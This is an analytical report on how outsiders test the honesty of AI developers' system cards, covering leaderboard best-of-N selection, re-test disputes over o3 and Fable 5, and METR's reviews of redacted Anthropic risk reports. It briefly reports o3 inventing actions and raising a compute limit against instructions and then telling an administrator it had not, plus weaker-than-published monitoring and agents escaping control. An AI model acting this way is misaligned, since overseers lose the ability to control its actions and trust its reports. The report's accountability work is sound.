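### What system cards allow

Funnel plots are almost useless for system cards, because a card usually gives one score per test and few others have measured the same thing. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score.

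Excess-significance tests fail because the results lack error bars. Outsiders can estimate some of the error themselves, as Reed and colleagues suggest developers do. A score of 60% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the number of questions is often in the paper that introduced the benchmark. But scores also depend on how a company runs the benchmark. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) notes that switching testing software can move a score by more than five points. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For the typical benchmark, public sources filled in only 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for. These figures measure how well people describe their results, not how many results they withhold.

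The scores on a card are also closely correlated. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models on the benchmarks they shared. Ten good scores on a card may therefore provide little more information than two or three, and a test that treats them as independent will exaggerate how surprising they are.

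Bunching tests look more promising, because safety frameworks contain thresholds that companies have reasons to stay under. For instance, the result of Anthropic's trial of plans for acquiring biological weapons was just under the company's threshold. But one near miss is weak evidence. Even if outsiders found ten results close to a threshold and eight were on the safe side, chance would produce at least that many about 5% of the time. Companies also define many of their thresholds in words rather than numbers, so bunching tests can't be applied to them. And Anthropic stopped running its trial once its models had the stronger safeguards. If other companies do the same, results just above a threshold will be rare even if nobody hides any.

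### The best of many attempts

A company can also mislead readers by running a test many times and publishing the best result. Suppose it trains 27 equally good versions of a model and tests each once. Their scores will still differ by chance. If this noise follows a bell curve, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true level. The figure is about 1.5 for ten versions and 2.5 for 100.

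Suppose that each version deceives its supervisors in 10% of cases, and the company tests each in 200 scenarios. The measured rates will then have a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points, so the best-scoring of the 27 versions will appear to deceive them only about 6% of the time. If the company publishes that figure, every number on its card is accurate, but readers who don't know about the other 26 tests will think the model is more honest than it is.

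Outsiders can look for selective reporting by repeating a test under slightly different conditions. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) did so for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that computers can search it by meaning. It varied the instructions, or prompt, given to each model and compared the resulting scores with the one the developer had reported. If developers chose their prompts without regard to the score, about half the reported scores should be above the median of the scores from the varied prompts. For most models, the reported scores were usually above it. The paper calls this "prompt hacking" but stresses that it need not be deliberate, since a developer may just report the prompt that worked best during development.

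### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena. In each "battle", a visitor puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. LMArena converts the votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their battles.

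*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) analysed about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. LMArena let developers test unreleased models on the site under code names, but it appeared to remove those battles from the data it published. The team therefore collected 5,864 more battles between January and March 2025, using a script that visited the site about 150 times a day and asked each model who it was. This did not affect the rankings, because LMArena discards votes when a model reveals its identity.

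*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard that identified themselves as Meta's in the weeks before Meta released Llama 4. It also found ten from Google and seven from Amazon, and another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images. Developers did not have to publish the scores of all the versions they tested. According to the paper's conference abstract, one company tested 27 private variants and then made a single model public, in second place.

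The count is approximate, because models' answers about who made them can be wrong. One of Meta's supposed variants named the company 73 times, but another did so only once. LMArena's experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. The team could not identify 14 other models. Still, when LMArena published a list of the paper's errors, it did not dispute the number of Meta variants.

How much a company gains by choosing the best version is more disputed. Singh and colleagues calculate that after 3,000 votes, a score has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points due to chance. The best of 27 identical models would therefore score about 13 points too high. In a simulation where the versions also differed in quality, testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the paper lists a gain of about 100 points from only ten versions, but this figure appears to be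 left over from an earlier draft.

The team also tested this on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of a model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answered that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. It estimated the gain from testing 50 versions at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said this would fade as new users voted. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticized the simulation for conflating luck with quality. If a company tests several versions and releases the one that people really prefer, the leaderboard has worked as intended. The Decoder reported that LMArena called this "a positive thing".

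LMArena is right to separate real quality from luck. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in an example from Singh and colleagues. The highest-scoring of 27 versions would then score about 42 points above the average version, with about 38 of those points due to real quality and only about four due to luck. New votes also gradually reduce the error due to luck. If LMArena pools them with the old votes, another 3,000 would halve that error.

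But the 38 points only benefit users if the company releases the version that earned them. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) offers some support for this concern in the case of Llama 4, quoting an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

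The two sides also disagree about whether the testing was secret. LMArena says it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as the site can handle. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena promised to state the rule more clearly. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release.

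The paper's other complaints are about fairness between developers. It estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, which could help them train models to do well there. It also found that LMArena had effectively retired 205 of the 243 public models but had officially listed only 47 as retired. LMArena agreed to mark retired models more clearly.

Published scores were only weak evidence of the private testing. Google's models took first place twice in one week in November 2024, which Singh and colleagues thought unlikely unless the company was testing several versions in parallel. The researchers could count the versions only because they observed them on the site during testing.

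### Which benchmarks developers report

*GardenBench* (2026) repeats a common criticism that developers publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and leave out the rest. Researchers have found this hard to measure because most scores are missing, for various reasons. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection contained only 23.3% of the possible scores, even after they removed the models and benchmarks with the fewest results. Scores were much more common for popular models on popular benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a missing score may reflect a country's or field's reporting habits rather than a weak model.

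*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a more direct test. It took nine recent benchmarks that at least one of eight leading developers had reported and ten that none had, and estimated the models' general ability from each group separately. If developers train their models for the benchmarks they report, or report only flattering scores, models should look better on the first group. They did, but only by the equivalent of two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced differences that large fairly often, with p-values from 0.1 to 0.37.

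The study found no significant evidence of strategic reporting, but with only 19 benchmarks, it could easily have missed a moderate amount. It also counted a benchmark as reported if any of the eight developers had ever used it, so it would not have detected a company that reported a benchmark for one model and dropped it for the next.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a tool that predicts a model's missing scores from its other scores, with a typical error of 4.6 points. Outsiders could use it to check whether a company tends to omit tests on which its model probably did badly. But the tool assumes that the missing scores resemble the available ones. If a generally strong model unexpectedly fails one test, the tool will predict a good score and miss the kind of result a company might most want to hide.

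### A test for omitted results

If outsiders can re-run the tests on an old system card, they can check whether the company dropped the ones with bad results from the new one. In an invented example, the old card has 20 tests, and outsiders find that the new model does worse than its predecessor on six. The new card leaves out five of the 20 tests, including four of those six.

There are 15,504 ways to choose five tests from 20:

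| Dropped tests on which the new model is worse | Ways to choose them | Probability if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,002 | 12.9% |
| 1 | 6,006 | 38.7% |
| 2 | 5,460 | 35.2% |
| 3 | 1,820 | 11.7% |
| 4 | 210 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 6 | 0.04% |

If the company omitted results at random, the overlap would be at least four in 216 of the 15,504 possible cases, or about 1.4% of the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, which works with small numbers and doesn't require the company to publish error bars.

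The 1.4% is the probability of this pattern if the company omitted tests at random, not the probability that the company is innocent. The probability of innocence also depends on how likely a company that hides bad results would be to produce the same pattern, and on how suspicious outsiders were to begin with. If such a company would produce the pattern half the time, the likelihood ratio is about 36, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 80%. But this calculation treats random omission as the only alternative to hiding, and companies seldom drop tests at random.

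For example, companies often retire tests that have become too easy. A model that scored 99% on a test leaves little room to improve, so its successor is more likely to show a slight decline on that test than on a harder one. A company that dropped its easiest tests could therefore produce the overlap without looking at the new results. The overlap is also weaker evidence if the four tests are variations on one task, because the model may have got worse only at that task and the company may have dropped all four tests in one decision, perhaps because the testing software no longer worked. The company may also never have run the dropped tests on the new model.

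The test is also sensitive to mistakes. If the outsiders were wrong about one of the four, and the new model was no worse on it, the probability rises from 1.4% to about 7%. Checking many pairs of cards can also mislead outsiders. If every company had dropped tests at random, outsiders who checked 50 pairs like this one would still have about a 50% chance of finding at least one overlap this large. They should therefore decide which cards to compare and what counts as "worse" before seeing the data, as researchers should with a trial's outcomes.

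A company's later behaviour can strengthen the case for selective reporting. If several unrelated tests each disappear when the score falls and return when it recovers, test retirement and broken software become poor explanations. This pattern would be evidence that the omissions followed the results, but outsiders still would not know who made the decision or why.

### Evidence on safety results

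Nobody appears to have used a statistical pattern to detect a missing safety result that a developer or an internal document later confirmed. The Llama 4 case comes closest to a confirmed example of selective reporting, but it concerned human preference ratings and benchmark scores rather than safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) criticises reporting only tests run with safeguards on, but readers can spot that without statistics.

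Independent results are more common for public safety benchmarks than for some other kinds. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source of results for 0.8% of pairings of a model with a safety benchmark, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks of agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. But many of the most important tests in system cards, including Anthropic's two-day weapons trial, are private or too expensive for outsiders to repeat.

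It is also harder to know which direction to test. A company nearly always wants a high score in mathematics, but it may have reasons to hide either a high or a low score in hacking. If outsiders choose the direction after seeing the scores, they double their chance of a false alarm.

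## Re-testing released models

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can repeat one of the company's tests and compare the scores, or look for failures that the system card does not mention. Unlike comparing documents, re-testing gives direct evidence of how the model behaves. But two honest testers can get very different scores, as a 2025 dispute over OpenAI's o3 showed.

### The o3 dispute

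FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, then unreleased, had solved about 25% of them. After the model's release in April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test and found that o3 solved about 10%, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025).

The 15-point gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's is unlikely to be due to chance. If OpenAI used the 180 problems available in late 2024, its score had a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. Epoch AI used 290 problems, so its score had a standard error of about 1.8 points. The gap is then roughly four times the standard error of the difference.

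Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests other explanations. OpenAI may have used more computing power per question, a different selection of problems, or a better scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests, so it could not tell which of these mattered.

According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the ARC Prize Foundation said the public o3 "is a different model" from the earlier version it had tested, and that every released version used less computing power. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for speed and everyday use. The lower figure that OpenAI had also given in December matched Epoch AI's result.

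The gap is therefore not evidence that OpenAI invented the 25%, although customers did get a weaker model than that figure suggested. Some critics worried instead that OpenAI might have trained o3 on the benchmark's problems, because it had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not explained its relationship with OpenAI clearly enough. But if OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, the released model would probably have done well in Epoch AI's test too.

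Both scores also came from a flawed test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

### Why honest scores differ

Outsiders often can't tell whether they are testing the same model as the developer. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers and found that seven published numerical safety results, but the public could not link those results to the version in use. Google, for example, offers a model name that always points to the latest stable version. OpenAI warns in its system card for o3 that the scores listed for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch.

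The scaffold and the connection to the model can matter even more. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold on a coding benchmark moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one benchmark depending on which programming interface it used. Companies that host other developers' models sometimes cut answers short or return errors, especially with new models, which testers are in the greatest hurry to assess.

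Safety scores also depend heavily on how testers ask the questions. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) scored 60,112 responses from six leading models under a plan registered in advance. In a further experiment, switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed measured safety by about five to 20 points. The two formats need different scoring methods, so the change doesn't mean the models became more or less safe. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and asks an independent team to repeat the work with another model.

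The choice of grader can have a similar effect. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gave models 440 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. One AI grader judged 3.4% of GPT-5.5's answers unsafe, while the benchmark's own grader, which checks whether an answer fulfils the request, flagged 17.0%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 5.5% and 23.2%. If a developer published the lower figure and an outsider the higher one, the developer would seem to have understated the problem by a factor of more than four, even though neither had made a mistake.

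Outsiders disagree with each other as well. Reuel and colleagues found that three organisations had reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9% on the same mathematics benchmark. Outside testers often omit the details that would explain such gaps. *Frontier Lag* (2026) looked at academic papers that tested models with an optional reasoning mode, and only 21.2% stated whether it was on. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers record the date, the exact model version and settings, and whether they got the same result after the provider updated the model.

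### How often developers' scores hold up

Developers' published scores have generally been accurate on a test that is easy to repeat. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight developers' models with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the largest was 2.8 points. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but chance alone would produce six or more higher scores about 14% of the time. The check could easily have missed exaggeration of three or four points, and it did not cover safety tests, which are harder to repeat.

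A developer can also report accurate scores but choose tests that make its model look good. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI (2026) ran it on cloud-based chips with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check that its setup worked. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance.

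On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. For example, it almost matched Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, with 90% against 91%, but scored only 44% on PortBench, a private programming test where Opus scored 60%.

CAISI's preliminary check makes a basic setup error unlikely, but CAISI's scaffold could still have suited some models better than others. The gap also does not show that DeepSeek hid bad results, since PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test and DeepSeek presumably had no score on it.

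### Safety failures that outsiders found

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, looked for dishonesty in a pre-release version of o3 and published its findings in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The model often described actions it had not taken. It claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so, and in some conversations said it had used a laptop. When users questioned these claims, it often made up more details to defend them. Transluce suggested that this might be partly because o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so it had to guess how it had reached an answer.

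OpenAI had disclosed related problems in o3's system card. It reported that o3 gave false answers to 33% of questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. The card also described a test by Apollo Research in which o3 was told not to change a limit of 100 computing credits. The model raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the limit. Readers of the card therefore already knew that o3 could lie about its actions. Transluce found a more ordinary form of the problem, but its tests could not show whether OpenAI had seen that form before release.

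A more recent re-test shows how a study's design can exaggerate a real failure. In February 2026, doctors at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical advice service. They wrote 60 scenarios and tested each in 16 variations, for 960 conversations in total. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the service underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies. Its suicide-crisis alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described a specific plan to harm themselves.

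*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objected to the doctors' exam-style test, in which the service had to choose one of four letters, rely on a single message and ask no questions. In its own experiments, more natural conversations raised accuracy by 6.4 points, and the models recognised one emergency, a dangerous complication of diabetes, every time. However, a follow-up, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), reports that in an asthma case the forced choice hurt GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models but not two Claude models.

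The exam format probably explains part of the 51.6% failure rate. But a 6.4-point improvement in overall accuracy is too small to explain all of it, and the objection about letters doesn't account for the misplaced suicide alerts.

### What outsiders could not check about Fable 5

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was unusually hard to re-test. It is a filtered public version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected users. The filters block some requests or pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Vals AI, an independent tester, measured a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures cut the score to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

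Testers can instead score only the questions that a model answers. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) did this and found that Fable 5 was at least as accurate as its two predecessors, even where its raw scores were lower. This method can overstate a model's accuracy if the questions it refuses are also the hardest. It also doesn't work when the model refuses almost everything. Vals AI reported nearly 100% refusals in biology and cybersecurity, two of the fields where outsiders would most want to check a developer's claims about dangerous abilities.

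The original *System Card* described another filter, which would limit Fable 5's effectiveness at building advanced AI models, and said this safeguard "will not be visible to the user". Anyone testing the model's ability to speed up AI research could have measured a deliberately weakened version without seeing any refusals. Anthropic later revised the card to describe a fallback to an Opus model instead.

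Nobody could re-test the model for part of June. According to *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), Anthropic withdrew it after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using it, and restored access on 1 July.

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private methods, and others on very large computing budgets or settings that customers could not use.

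CAISS found that outsiders lacked the means to check those test results. It did not run the tests and get lower scores, so its finding is not evidence that the results were wrong. CAISS found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but thought Anthropic disclosed more than either company about comparisons with rivals and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

The card included a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research. CAISS also objected that Anthropic had placed this and other declines beneath a reassuring headline, though Anthropic had not withheld the finding.

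One of the declines is open to dispute. CAISS says the new model is worse at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. In the card's summary, Anthropic calls the model's resistance to malicious attacks broadly comparable to that of earlier models and reports its best result yet on an outside test of prompt injection. The two may be relying on different tests. An outsider with the same tools and settings could check whether that explains the disagreement.

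### Whether the developer already knew

Even a perfect re-test can show only that a model has a flaw, not that the developer found it first. The failure rate gives some indication of whether it did. If a model fails 10% of the time, a company that ran 200 similar tests would almost certainly have seen a failure. If the rate is 0.1%, the company would have an 82% chance of seeing none (0.999^200). This inference depends on the company having run similar tests, and it may never have thought to look for a flaw that outsiders find easily.

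To close the gap, outsiders need a dated record of the developer's own result. The developer may supply one, for instance by publishing an older model's score when it introduces a new model. Otherwise the record may come from an evaluator with private access, staff or internal files. Outsiders can start by asking the developer whether it ran the test before release, on which version, and with what result. They should also repeat their own test on the oldest version still available, since an update may have introduced the flaw.

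Outsiders can more easily establish what a company knew later, by telling it what they found and testing again. Reuters did this with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after X announced limits on sexualised images in January 2026. Nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Five days after first asking the companies for comment, the reporters tried again, and Grok complied in 29 of 43 cases. The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance.

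ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests. X's announcement had mainly concerned images in public posts, so the failures in private chats did not necessarily contradict it. But by the second round, X and xAI had received questions about the problem. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies", and neither company told Reuters whether it had changed anything between the two rounds.

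## Outside reviewers who see the unpublished evidence

A few outsiders have seen evidence that developers left out of their public reports. A company shows them internal results or lets them interview its staff, and in return they promise to keep most of what they learn secret. They can't publish a finding the company withheld, but they can often tell readers that it exists, or that the full evidence is less reassuring than the public version. Most of the known examples come from METR, which reviewed a series of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

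### How a reviewer can reveal a gap

Many of METR's reviews include a redaction statement, which says whether the developer removed anything and whether that mattered to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes one for a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can therefore assume that the other redactions don't hide anything that would overturn the findings.

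The opposite statement, that a company removed important evidence, is harder to interpret. A company worried about its rivals would remove the same figures whether they were alarming or reassuring, so the removal alone barely changes the odds that they were bad. The reviewer's conclusion is more informative because the reviewer reached it after reading the removed material.

Reviewers can also list the kinds of evidence they saw but are not allowed to describe. Such a list can show that the company made a particular measurement, which makes its silence about the result much more informative.

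Reviewers can also ask the developer for specific assurances. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered when METR tested GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model's abilities were not misleading. A reviewer can publish its questions without breaking any confidence, and readers can then see which ones the company declined to answer. A false answer would also be harder for the company to excuse later than an omission.

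Finally, a reviewer can reach a different conclusion from the developer, or the same conclusion for different reasons. But two people can disagree about the same evidence, so readers should look for signs that the private material caused the difference.

### Who controls the reviewer's text

METR did its first review of this kind on a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own. Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal team of critics all the text it had removed from the public version and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately.

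Readers could infer from this that Anthropic had acceptable reasons for its redactions, but not that the missing passages were harmless. The review also covered only text that Anthropic had written and then removed. If a bad result had never been in the draft, METR would have had no redaction to judge. METR said at the time that its methods would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review.

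For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that the public version left out and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's later work for Anthropic varied widely in what the reviewers saw and in what the company could do to their text:

| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights over METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests over ten business days | Could review and edit it, but METR approved the final version |
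| 20 October | Misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| 5 November | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose this |

The Mythos 5.1 text appeared in Anthropic's system card. METR (2026) later posted it and noted that Anthropic had been able to edit METR's draft. Someone who read only the card might have thought METR wrote the summary alone.

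On 15 October Anthropic announced broader access for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The company therefore wants evaluators to see nearly as much as its own staff do and to publish their reasoning. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and almost the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

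The formal terms of a review are a poor guide to how much the reviewer can reveal. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but made no redactions. It had weaker rights over the November assessment but removed most of the best evidence, probably because METR had seen far more in November that would be valuable to a competitor. But the October review doesn't show that a veto is harmless, because readers might never hear of a review that a company vetoed.

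### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The clearest known gap between a public and a private report concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made this work significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Doubling matters because Anthropic's safety framework uses it as an early warning threshold.

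METR read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

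In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement matched its central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the uncertainty. If the best estimate of the speed-up is 1.97 and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance that the true figure is above two is about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but hardly enough to make "not yet" a good summary.

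If Brinsa's account of the private wording is right, Anthropic disclosed only part of the finding. The public knew that the speed-up was large, but not that the company considered a figure above two plausible. Trade secrecy could justify removing the measurements behind the estimate. It is a weaker reason for leaving out the uncertainty, since a rival would learn no technique from it. Anthropic may have just wanted a short summary, and its motive isn't clear from the private text.

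Nobody could have found this by checking the public report against the framework, because both would have shown a company below its threshold. Readers learned of the discrepancy on 5 November, 12 weeks after Anthropic published the risk report.

### What METR could and could not publish

On the same day, METR published a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In it, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

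Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's table of the evidence METR saw but could not describe publicly. This evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in the methods for building models), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders therefore know that Anthropic has such evidence, and they can ask for it by name.

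METR could still publish its main conclusion. Most of the team thought that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

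METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If the old pace of research is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI added 0.8 and other factors added 0.2. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). A company could therefore truthfully say that AI had not doubled its speed even after its overall pace had doubled. So even if we ignore the difference in dates, METR's October estimate alone doesn't contradict what Anthropic published in August. The evidence of a gap in the August report comes from the private version.

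Redactions can also make the published evidence unrepresentative. Brinsa reports that METR was able to publish the full results of informal polls in which Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered these polls very loose evidence, but better measurements stayed secret.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as hinting that the secret evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The data on unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. But METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. The secret evidence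 may have moved METR towards its conclusion even though it fell far short of proof.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR therefore had no finding to redact, but Anthropic presumably knows how it divides its computing power. Because METR disclosed the change, outsiders can ask for the figure, though they have no good basis for guessing whether it is embarrassing.

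Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Helping other companies go faster is also a safety concern, since few people worried about the pace of AI want every developer to match the fastest. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, and METR itself regretted that reliance.

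### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the case for it

In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether its models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence. It relied instead on evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

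Much of the problem was a survey of Anthropic staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". That is presumably the reassuring answer in a survey about whether a model can do a researcher's job, but a single miscount looks more like carelessness than concealment. The reviewers were better able to find it than ordinary readers were. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material they received, including the survey questions and details of how Anthropic had followed up with participants.

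METR published both its original review and an updated one, which reflected Anthropic's planned changes. The original is a record of the company's first account, much like a saved copy of a web page. Without it, readers of a corrected report would not know what had been wrong. METR (2026) had also published both reviews in March, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6.

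The updated May review did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the private evidence out of its public report. The 2025 review had assessed Anthropic's redactions, so a reader who knew that review might wrongly assume METR had approved the later omissions too.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), indicated more clearly what the unpublished evidence supported. It assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human wishes was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made the models safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

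The reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made them think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. By reporting this, they let public readers know that the published evidence was too reassuring, without revealing how to evade the monitoring. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to withhold the examples, since they might help someone, or a future model, avoid detection. But it could have said in general terms that they were less reassuring than the published ones.

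This review by Jurkovic and colleagues was relatively light and relied entirely on the internal version of the risk report. The reviewers could therefore detect a difference between the internal and published versions, but not a problem that Anthropic had left out of both. Anthropic could have vetoed their criticism but let it stand. According to the reviewers, the company's feedback led only to minor changes and did not alter any of their conclusions.

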